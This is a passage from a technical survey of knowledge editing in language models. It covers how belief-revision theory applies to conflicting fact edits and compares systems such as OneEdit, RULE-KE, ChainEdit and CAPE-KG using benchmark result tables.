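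The theory also leaves open who Marie's husband is afterwards. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed further rules for repeated revision in 1997. Under one rule, if a second input contradicts the first, the result should be the same as if the agent had received only the second. Marie is then married to Pierre again, provided that the two marriage rules count as part of the logic and nothing in the original beliefs rules out a marriage between Jacques and Maurice. This result is sensible if the first edit was simply a mistake, but wrong if Marie really had divorced Pierre and the edit gave the wrong name for her new husband.

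Two agents can have the same beliefs but need to revise them differently. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and, separately, that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support it and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. Both expect Smith to vote in favour. When they learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects her vote, but Bob no longer does. Similarly, a model's answers before an edit don't show which of its facts depend on which others, so they can't determine what it should answer afterwards.

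### Consistent end states for Marie and Jacques

The table lists consistent outcomes of the reverse edit, with the assumption that each one needs.

| Marie's husband | Jacques's wife | Extra assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Maurice | The later edit overrides the earlier one, but Marie's marriage to Pierre is over |
| Pierre | Maurice | The later edit overrides the earlier one, and the original fact returns |
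| Jacques | Marie | The source of the first edit is more reliable |
| Formerly Jacques | Maurice now, Marie before | The edits describe different times |
| Jacques | Marie and Maurice | Jacques can have two wives |
| One man called Jacques | Maurice, married to another Jacques | The two edits use one name for two people |
| Pierre | Unknown | Neither edit is reliable enough to accept |

Logic alone would also permit a marriage that holds from one side only, but nobody who understands the word "wife" would choose that.

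Under ConflictEdit's convention, the later edit wins. This rules out the third and last outcomes, though either may be better for a list compiled from rumours. Philosophers call a procedure non-prioritised if it can reject new information. In one version, the agent accepts a new sentence only if the sentence has more value than the beliefs it contradicts.

The fourth outcome depends on the distinction philosophers draw between revision, which is learning more about an unchanged world, and updating, which is learning that the world has changed. Suppose someone knows that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If they learn that it held a book all along, they can conclude that it held no magazine. If they learn that someone has just put a book there, there may be a magazine there too. Attaching a time to each sentence separates the two cases. The triples (Marie, husband, Jacques)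 and (Jacques, wife, Maurice) have no times, so an editor can't distinguish a correction from a remarriage.

### Missing information and the cost of coherence

A single edit can have the same problem. Hase and colleagues ask what should follow if Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots. They could both be American, both be Canadian, or both come from a third country. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it is unclear which of these worlds is most similar, so nobody can say what probability an edited model should give to "American" after "Obama's nationality is". Even a simpler edit, such as that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, leaves the new address unspecified.

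Slocum and colleagues remove this ambiguity by choosing the possible world in advance and describing it in detail. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of a year might change, or something else might keep it the same. A detailed description can specify which, while a triple has no room to do so.

A triple also lacks the context people use to judge a claim. An edit that puts the Space Needle in London comes with no source, supporting evidence or surrounding conversation. Hase and colleagues point out that developers may want a model to accept any edit they make themselves but resist false claims from users, so the right response to the same sentence depends on who supplied it.

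Checking every consequence would also take a lot of computation. A list of 10,000 edits contains about 50 million pairs, and a composite conflict involves a third fact as well. AGM avoids this difficulty by assuming an agent that already knows everything its beliefs imply. Hase and colleagues argue that a rational agent should stop checking at some point and pursue its other goals, as people do when something puzzles them. They found no earlier work that held the amount of computation constant when comparing editors, so an editor that updates more linked facts may do so only because it used more computation.

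### A test against exact probabilities

To avoid some of these uncertainties, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answer. They took 100,000 facts covering ten relations from Wikidata and linked the relations in pairs, so that a person's place of education affected their likely occupation. They then generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences, some of them deliberately false, and trained an 83-million-parameter language model on this text alone. The model memorised more than 90% of the facts.

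For comparison, they fitted a Bayesian model to the same text. It estimates each fact by counting how often each object appears, after adding one to every count. For a linked fact, it averages over the possible causes:

p(occupation | person) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school | person)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an edit raises the probability that Arthur Green attended a school of architecture to 95%. If 70% of that school's students become architects, compared with 10% of students elsewhere, the probability that he is an architect becomes 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 67%. In the reported results, each edit counted as enough observations to give its object a probability of at least 95%.

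Hase and colleagues edited the model with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, which they used to add a rank-one change to the second matrix of the MLP layers. They describe this version as extremely similar to ROME. They ran it for 40 gradient steps per edit and created 5,000 test cases. The table shows how often the language model's answer agreed with the Bayesian model, first over all edits and then over those where the answer to the linked question should change.

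| Question | All edits, before (%) | All edits, after (%) | Linked answer should change, before (%) | Linked answer should change, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 96 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Linked fact, same subject | 93 | 76 | 97 | 1 |
| Edited relation, another subject | 92 | 91 | 91 | 90 |
| Linked relation, another subject | 92 | 92 | 98 | 98 |

The edits always succeeded on their own prompts and barely affected other subjects, so this editor would do well on the usual efficacy and specificity scores. But when an edit should have changed a linked answer, the model gave the right new answer in only 1% of cases. For example, changing where Grace Stone Coates studied should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make this change.

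The correct answer changed and the model most likely kept the old one, so the fall from 97% to 1% doesn't mean that the edits destroyed the linked facts. The smaller fall over all edits, from 93% to 76%, fits this reading if the linked answer should have changed in about a fifth of the cases.

The results were similar for probabilities. On the edits that should change a linked answer, the average gap between the language model's probability and the Bayesian one fell from 0.20 to 0.04 for the edited fact, but rose from 0.34 to 0.59 for the linked fact. The model also failed to assign the same probability to a fact and to the statement that the fact is true. The two differed by an average of 0.38 before the edit and 0.53 after it.

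The gap of 0.38 shows that the model was incoherent before it was edited, so the editor isn't responsible for all of the failure. The model may also never have learned to infer an occupation from a school. It could memorise both facts separately, and about 80% of the facts in the text had no known cause to infer them from. Hase and colleagues could have tested this by asking the unedited model to predict the occupations of people whose schools it knew but whose jobs never appeared in training. They acknowledge that a larger model might do better, and that their Bayesian standard depends on choices such as which relations affect which others.

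The Bayesian approach could also handle two contradictory edits, but only if each one has a weight. If one edit counts as 300 observations and the other as 100, and the original text mentions neither object, the first object is about three times as likely as the second. An ordinary edit doesn't include a weight, so someone has to choose one.

### Leaving consistency to the maintainers

One reply is that nobody should expect a language model to keep its facts consistent. Some researchers describe models as knowledge bases, which store what people put into them and have no aims of their own. Hase and colleagues explain that, on this view, a model's developers are to blame for its contradictions and responsible for removing them.

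This suits weight editors, since they write whatever values they receive. It also leaves the decision to people who can find out when an edit was made, where it came from and whether two names refer to the same person. Hase and colleagues object that developers also train models, at least to some extent, to be truthful and consistent, so a model isn't only a store. How far that training goes is unknown, and maintainers have little reason to rely on it, given the results on linked facts.

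Contradictions are harder to find in a model than in a database, because maintainers can list and search a database's contents but can only sample a model's answers. They can compare edits 1 and 2 before applying either, because both are on the list of edits, but they can't check an edit against every fact the model learned in training. In the ThinkEval example, Harry Potter's old school still followed from facts about Gryffindor that were not on any list.

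## Resolving conflicts and adding implied facts before editing

Because maintainers can't search a model's weights for contradictions, several systems keep a knowledge graph, a database of fact triples, alongside the model. They check each new edit against the graph and settle any conflict there before changing the model. *Overcoming the Impedance Mismatch* (2026) explains that a graph suits this job because it is easy to change locally, whereas facts overlap in a model's weights, so changing one can disturb others. But the graph can only reveal conflicts between facts it contains, and someone still has to decide which fact to keep.

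### The procedure, applied to the family list

1. Record each edit as a triple, with its date, its source and a fixed identifier for every person or place.
2. Search the graph for facts with the same subject and relation, inverse facts, and facts that clash through a rule.
3. Choose a winner by a stated policy, such as the latest edit, the first edit or the most trusted source.
4. Retract the loser from the graph, and from the model if an editor has already written it there.
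5. Derive the facts that follow from the winner, and put these through steps 2 to 4 as well.
6. Edit the model with the set that remains.

The policy can change the result completely. The table applies three policies to the six edits about Anna's family.

| Policy | Edits that survive | Anna's husband | David's wife | Clara's father | Clara's home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest edit | 2, 3, 6 | Open | Fiona | George | Nice |
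| First edit | 1, 4 | David | Anna | David, by the rule | Paris |
| Most trusted source | 1, 3, 6 | David | Anna | George | Nice |

The last row shows the result if a civil registry supplied edits 1, 3 and 6 and the owner trusts the registry more than the rule that a mother's husband is the child's father. David is then Clara's stepfather, which may well be true. Under the first-edit policy, that rule overrides the statement about George and makes David her father. A policy therefore has to rank rules as well as sources.

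When edits conflict, most researchers choose the latest one. *WilKE* (2024), which presents an editor for long sequences of edits, states as a principle that later edits have higher priority. To retract an edit, it proposes running the same editor again to write the old fact back. This round edit restores the old answer but can leave other correct answers less likely than before.

### How OneEdit checks an edit against its graph

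*OneEdit* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that retracts an edit by subtracting its saved weight change. An interpreter, a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters, decides whether a user's sentence is a question or an edit, and turns edits into triples. A controller compares each triple with a knowledge graph. An editor then updates the graph, edits the language model with an existing method such as MEMIT, and saves the weight change from each edit.

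For a coverage edit, the controller follows three rules.

- If the graph already holds the same triple, it does nothing.
- If the graph holds a different object for that subject and relation, it subtracts the saved update for the old object, removes the old triple, adds the new one and edits the model.
- If the graph holds neither, it adds the triple and edits the model.

With the family list, the controller would skip edit 5, the duplicate. When edit 6 arrived, the controller would subtract the Paris update and then write Nice. The first rule works only if the graph matches the model. If the graph already lists Paris as Clara's home but the model still answers "Lyon", the controller skips a needed edit.

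Zhang and colleagues state that the subtraction perfectly eliminates the earlier edit. That fails if a later edit used the same key, as with the Paris and Nice edits. If the edit about Clara's father came after the Paris edit, subtracting the Paris update would also shift the layer's output away from the value for George. The controller would then have to reapply the edit about her father, which the published algorithm doesn't do.

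For reverse edits, the controller looks up the relation's inverse. If one exists, it stores the fact in both directions, checks both for conflicts and edits the model with both. In Li and colleagues' example, the first edit would add "Marie's husband is Jacques" and "Jacques's wife is Marie". The second edit, "Jacques's wife is Maurice", then has the same subject and relation as a stored fact, so the hidden conflict becomes an ordinary coverage edit.

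The controller also has to retract "Marie's husband is Jacques", the half that ROME and MEMIT left almost untouched in ConflictEdit. This triple has a different subject and relation from both triples that the new edit adds, so the check for coverage edits won't find it. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Ivana Trump marries Riccardo Mazzucchelli after her divorce from Donald Trump, and report that the system rolls back the outdated knowledge. Their pseudocode doesn't specify that retracting one direction of a fact also retracts the other, so an implementation would need to add this.

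If the system subtracts both saved updates, the model should return to its original answer for Marie, which was Pierre. That is the right result if the edit was a mistake, but not if there was a real divorce.

The controller also strengthens the edit by adding facts near the edited subject in the graph and facts that follow by logical rules. It has no separate procedure for composite conflicts, but running the derived facts through the coverage check would catch some of these conflicts.

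### What OneEdit gains and loses

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on GPT-J and Qwen2-7B, using two sets of invented changes to facts about American politicians and academics. They used a graph that began with about 500 Wikidata entities. To simulate several users, they changed the same fact two or three times, with a different object each time. The methods they compared included GRACE, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and stores edits in a separate codebook.

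The table gives the results on GPT-J, using the politicians set for single edits. Reliability is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer, and locality is the share of unrelated answers that stay the same. Reverse questions test the edited fact in the opposite direction, and one-hop questions need one further fact.

| Edits per fact | Method | Reliability | Locality | Reverse | One-hop |
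|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | MEMIT | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.581 | 0.402 |
| One | OneEdit with MEMIT | 0.995 | 0.947 | 0.957 | 0.713 |
| One | GRACE | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One | OneEdit with GRACE | 0.951 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.928 |
| Two | MEMIT | 0.998 | 0.421 | 0.156 | 0.399 |
| Two | OneEdit with MEMIT | 0.833 | 0.989 | 0.849 | 0.706 |
| Two | GRACE | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
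| Two | OneEdit with GRACE | 0.952 | 1.000 | 0.802 | 0.730 |

The large gains on reverse and one-hop questions come mainly from writing the implied facts into the model. They don't show that the model infers anything, or that the controller resolves conflicts well. Only the rows with two edits per fact involve a conflict. In those rows, MEMIT alone gave the latest answer in 99.8% of cases, compared with 83.3% with OneEdit. Plain overwriting gave the newest object more reliably, which agrees with ConflictEdit's results for coverage edits on GPT-J.

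If subtraction restored the original weights exactly, the second edit should have succeeded about as often as a single edit. It did with GRACE, but with MEMIT, reliability fell from 0.995 to 0.833, so either the retraction was imperfect or edits to other facts had accumulated. Accumulation seems likely, at least in the baseline runs, because ROME's locality fell from 0.982 to 0.040, far more than one extra edit should cause.

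OneEdit's clearest advantage in that test was in preserving unrelated answers, but this depended on the model. On Qwen2-7B, MEMIT's locality was still 0.998 after two edits per fact, which left almost no room to improve. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much of the first user's answer remained, and for reverse conflicts they give only a worked example.

The OneEdit paper also reports that the system cuts editing time by 40% with two users and 70% with three. But on GPT-J, it compares 10 seconds for a single OneEdit edit with 18 seconds for two MEMIT edits and 26 seconds for three. OneEdit saves time only when a user restores an earlier fact whose update the system has kept. Its interpreter also needs about 6 GB of extra memory.

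OneEdit's performance also depends on how many facts it adds. When it added few, it answered one-hop questions worse than the editor it used, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to errors in turning sentences into triples. When it added many, its score levelled off with GRACE as the editor and fell with MEMIT. Many of the added facts probably share the edited subject's key because they cluster around that subject, and sharing a key weakens MEMIT's edits.

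### Deriving implied facts with RULE-KE

OneEdit takes many of its extra facts from nearby parts of the graph. In *Leveraging Logical Rules in Knowledge Editing*, Cheng, Ali and colleagues (2024) instead derive the other facts that an edit should change. Their system, RULE-KE, adds these changes to the list of edits before an existing editor applies them.

It first runs the rule-mining program AMIE-3 on Wikidata. A typical rule is

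company(x, y) ∧ owner(y, z) → boss(x, z)

so the owner of a person's company is that person's boss. Each rule receives a support value α between 0 and 1, which indicates how likely the rule is to hold.

Next, RULE-KE finds the rules that apply to an edit. It turns the edit's relation and each relation in a rule's conditions into vectors, then computes the cosine similarity between the edit's vector and each of the others. It keeps the rule if the highest similarity multiplied by α exceeds 0.8, so an edit that uses "works for" can activate a rule about "company".

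Suppose Tom's company changes from Amazon to Twitter. The rule requires Twitter's owner, so RULE-KE looks for an edit that names the owner. If it finds none, it queries a language model, which returns "Elon Musk". The system then adds an edit that sets Tom's boss to Elon Musk, with a blank placeholder as the old object.

Some edits match the second condition of a rule instead of the first. If an edit changes Twitter's owner, for example, RULE-KE has to work backwards to find who is employed there. Many people are, but the method returns only one. Cheng and colleagues found that many failures came from questions of this kind, such as "Who holds the nationality of America?"

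To test the method, they wrote RKE-EVAL, a set of 2,947 questions based on 17 rules. Each question needs several facts, and most involve an edit. The table shows accuracy without and with RULE-KE when the system holds the edits for one question, 100 questions or all of them. The first three methods edit the weights of LLaMA-2-7B-chat. TEMPLE-MQA keeps edits in an external memory and uses GPT-3.5 here.

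| Method | One question's edits (%) | 100 questions' edits (%) | All edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 3.62 → 11.82 | 2.05 → 2.66 | 0.29 → 0.52 |
| ROME | 11.39 → 22.02 | 4.64 → 7.02 | 0.38 → 0.40 |
| MEMIT | 15.14 → 29.07 | 5.65 → 10.19 | 0.54 → 0.95 |
| TEMPLE-MQA | 37.29 → 65.21 | 35.97 → 61.18 | 33.56 → 54.68 |

RULE-KE nearly doubled MEMIT's accuracy in each column, but with all the edits in place MEMIT still answered fewer than 1% of the questions, since deriving the right facts helps little if the editor can't retain them. On MQuAKE-CF-3K, whose questions were not built around rules, MEMIT's gain with only one question's edits applied was smaller, from 14.33% to 18.67%.

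RKE-EVAL also scores answers as if its rules were always true. Under one rule, a person's native language is the official language of their country, and under another, their nationality is that of the country where they were born. A system can therefore get credit for a false answer by applying a rule to someone it doesn't fit.

At the 0.8 threshold, the derived facts made the memory of edits about 3.9 times as large. Accuracy fell slightly on questions that no edit affected, perhaps because the extra entries made it harder to retrieve the right one. RULE-KE also merges the derived facts with the original edits without checking for conflicts, so the derivation step can create the conflicts that the rest of the procedure is meant to remove. If two rules give Tom different bosses, or a derived boss contradicts one in the original edits, both edits go to the editor.

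### ChainEdit and Alice's new father

*ChainEdit* uses the same general approach but filters its rules with the model itself. Its researchers sampled 10,000 facts for each relation they wanted to cover, then searched Wikidata for other paths that frequently connected the same pairs of entities. This produced 3,120 candidate rules. They rewrote each rule as a sentence, had the model rate it on a five-level scale from "true" to "uncertain", and kept those rated "true" or "usually true". In the main version, people then selected from the remaining rules.

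The system then turns each rule into instructions for particular edits. When a person's father changes, one instruction replaces the person's mother with the new father's spouse. Another instruction applies when a father's spouse changes. For example, when an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, whose mother is Rose, the system prompts the model with "The spouse of Carol is" and gets "Mary". An ordinary editor then applies two edits in one batch: the original edit about Carol and the derived edit that changes Alice's mother from Rose to Mary.

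ChainEdit's main test used RippleEdits, a benchmark of questions about the consequences of an edit. The researchers made one edit, asked the questions, and then undid the edit before making the next. In the table, "logical generalisation" is accuracy on facts that the edit should also change, and "success" is the share of original edits that worked. MEMIT-Merge is Dong and colleagues' variant of MEMIT for making several edits to one subject.

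| Model | Editor | Logical generalisation, without → with ChainEdit (%) | Success, without → with ChainEdit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 18.6 → 58.7 | 99.8 → 90.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT-Merge | 19.3 → 61.5 | 98.8 → 98.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | LoRA | 23.7 → 65.7 | 100.0 → 99.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MEMIT | 22.1 → 55.8 | 99.0 → 87.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MEMIT-Merge | 22.3 → 61.5 | 99.0 → 96.6 |
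| Qwen2.5-1.5B | LoRA | 17.6 → 59.6 | 100.0 → 100.0 |

The method raised logical generalisation by 34 to 42 points in every row. The researchers had mined rules for the relations that RippleEdits uses, so the gain would probably be smaller on a list with other relations. For the RippleEdits relations, the result is strong evidence that adding an implied fact works better than relying on the model to infer it.

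A variant of the test supports the same conclusion. The question included the missing intermediate fact, so the model only had to combine that fact with the edit. With MEMIT-Merge on Llama-3-8B, logical generalisation was still only 33.1% without ChainEdit, compared with 67.6% with it.

### Three ways the derivation can fail

The rule may not fit the case. If Carol had Alice with Rose before he married Mary, ChainEdit wrongly replaces Rose with Mary as Alice's mother. Neither the edit nor the rule contains the date that would reveal this error. Some rules also allow two opposite conclusions. If an edit makes Alice Carol's sibling, the two should have the same father, but either one's father could be changed to match the other's. ChainEdit's instructions can express both options and let a user choose.

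Screening the rules produced mostly small gains. With about 180 rules in each set and Qwen2.5-1.5B as the model, screening by the model's ratings raised MEMIT-Merge's logical generalisation from 53.0% to 60.0%, while MEMIT and LoRA gained less than 2 points. This may mean that the mined rules were already good, or that RippleEdits rarely tests the exceptions. A high score attached to a rule does not necessarily mean that the rule is reliable. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, a question built from the rule about shared thumbnail images received a score of 0.98, but the score measures confidence in the extracted answer, not in the rule.

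The model may also name the wrong spouse. ChainEdit reports that logical generalisation for MEMIT-Merge on Llama-3-8B rose from 61.5% to 71.0% when the test included only questions whose intermediate facts the model could supply. Some failures therefore seem to occur because the model and the benchmark disagree about those facts. Errors from the rule and the query also compound. If the rule fits 90% of cases and the model independently names the right spouse in 80%, both will be right, and so give the correct mother, only 72% of the time.

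Other edits in the same list can make the model's answer out of date. Suppose one of them changes Carol's spouse from Mary to Ruth. RULE-KE would search the list first and find Ruth. ChainEdit queries the model, which hasn't yet received that edit and still outputs "Mary". The edit about Ruth triggers its own instruction to update the mothers of Carol's children, but the unedited model wouldn't include Alice among them. Deriving facts from the graph repeatedly until no new ones appear would avoid this.

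Finally, both edits are about Alice and share her key, so MEMIT averages them. The researchers attribute MEMIT's drop in success from 99.8% to 90.0% to such same-subject edits. MEMIT-Merge recovered nearly all of the loss for single edits. In batches of 100 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, MEMIT-Merge's success rate was 91.5% with ChainEdit and 97.8% without it.

A cautious owner can treat a derived fact as a proposal. The graph would record which edit and rule produced "Alice's mother is Mary", and rank it below any directly stated fact. It would keep Rose as Alice's mother until a person checked the new fact. If someone later withdrew the edit about Carol, the record would also show that the fact about Mary should be removed. Neither RULE-KE nor ChainEdit describes such a record.

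### Answering from a graph instead of editing the weights

Some systems store new facts in a graph or list and look them up when a user asks a question, instead of editing the model's weights. The owner can then retract a fact by deleting its entry. The main tests use multi-hop questions, which require a chain of facts. In an example from *MQuAKE* (2023), which introduced the standard benchmark, an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister should also change the answer to a question about the prime minister's spouse.

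A lookup system has to use a new fact over what the model learned in training. *DeepEdit* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this one reasoning step at a time. The model proposes a step, the system retrieves the stored facts closest to it, and the same model checks which candidates are relevant and don't conflict with the new knowledge. This resolves conflicts between old and new facts, but it doesn't provide a way to choose between two new facts that contradict each other.

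CAPE-KG, presented by Deng, Han and colleagues (2025) in *Consistency-Aware Parameter-Preserving Knowledge Editing Framework for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, stores unedited facts in a base graph and the edits for each case in a separate overlay. A case might be one user or one test question. Within a case, the current edit for a given subject and relation takes precedence, and the base fact applies where there is no edit. The system splits each question into smaller ones and sends each of these to the overlay if its subject or relation appears among the case's edits, and to the base graph otherwise.

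In one example, two cases give different countries of origin for K-pop, Turkey and Germany. A system with a single shared graph has to discard one of them. CAPE-KG keeps both and uses whichever belongs to the question's case. This avoids the conflict without settling which answer is right, which suits users who have different assumptions. The owner of the family list wants one answer for everyone, so all six edits would belong to one case, where newer edits would replace older ones that conflict with them.

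The precedence rule also compares only subjects and relations. Edits 1 and 2 differ in both, so CAPE-KG would store "Anna's husband is David" next to "David's wife is Fiona". It would then give contradictory answers when asked about Anna's husband and David's wife, as would a model edited with MEMIT.

The table shows accuracy on MQuAKE-CF-3K with LLaMA-2-7B. PokeMQA and KEDKG are earlier systems that also leave the weights unchanged, and KEDKG keeps all edits in one graph. The last column uses a stricter measure from *PokeMQA* (2023), which also requires every intermediate answer to match the expected chain.

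| Method | One question's edits (%) | 100 questions' edits (%) | All edits (%) | All edits, whole chain correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 14.97 | 9.40 | 2.30 | 0.37 |
| PokeMQA | 44.13 | 37.33 | 32.83 | 23.87 |
| KEDKG | 66.80 | 58.50 | 48.30 | 43.90 |
| CAPE-KG | 78.03 | 78.93 | 78.38 | 70.84 |

CAPE-KG's accuracy stays level as the number of edits grows, while KEDKG's falls by 18 points. Much of that difference comes from the benchmark. Each MQuAKE question was meant to have its own set of edits, and Wang and colleagues found that loading all the sets together made the expected answers to 998 of the 3,000 questions wrong. A system that applied every edit correctly to one shared graph would therefore score only about 67%. CAPE-KG scores 78% because it avoids this problem by using information about which edits belong to which question.

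Wang and colleagues removed the affected questions, leaving a cleaner set of 2,002. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *MQuAKE-Remastered* that multi-hop editing can advance only with reliable evaluations. CAPE-KG leads KEDKG by 11 points in the first column, which gives the fairest comparison because it includes no edits from other questions.

Arbitration probably contributes little to that lead. In a second experiment, Deng and colleagues removed one component at a time from the full system, which scored between 79% and 80%. Removing the retrieval component lowered accuracy by 26 to 28 points, while removing the component that isolates and arbitrates updates lowered it by 2 to 5 points. They explain that this component can help only where the data contain conflicts, and a single question's edits rarely contradict each other.

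In lookup systems, an error at any step can spoil the rest of the chain. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing via Critic-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning*, by Li, Tian and colleagues, describes pipelines that retrieve one fact after another as brittle for this reason. The old fact also remains in the model's weights, so the model can still give it when a question bypasses the graph.

### Which step handles which interaction

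The table matches each kind of interaction with the step that handles it. The evidence is strongest for adding implied facts and weakest for composite conflicts, where the outcome of a contradictory pair has not been scored for any system described here.

| Interaction | Step that handles it | Evidence | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Skip the edit if the graph already holds the triple | Follows from OneEdit's algorithm | Duplicates under different names, and graphs that don't match the model |
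| Coverage edit | Subtract the saved update, then write the new object | OneEdit preserved unrelated facts on GPT-J, but with MEMIT only 83% of second edits succeeded | Retraction after other edits to the same subject |
| Simultaneous contradiction | Choose one edit by policy before building the batch | Zheng and colleagues' two-stage remedy, which also added supporting facts | Choosing a winner without adding facts, and policies based on trust |
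| Reverse edit | Store both directions and retract both | One worked case in OneEdit | ConflictEdit's pairs after arbitration |
| Composite edit | Derive facts from each edit and check them for clashes | RULE-KE and ChainEdit test only the derivation | Whether the check finds such pairs and picks a sensible winner |
| Different attributes of one subject | Use an editor designed for shared subjects | With ChainEdit, MEMIT-Merge kept 98% success on Llama-3-8B | Long sequences of enlarged batches |
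| Implied fact missing from the list | Derive it and add it to the batch | ChainEdit gained 34 to 42 points, and RULE-KE nearly doubled MEMIT's accuracy | How often the derived facts are true |
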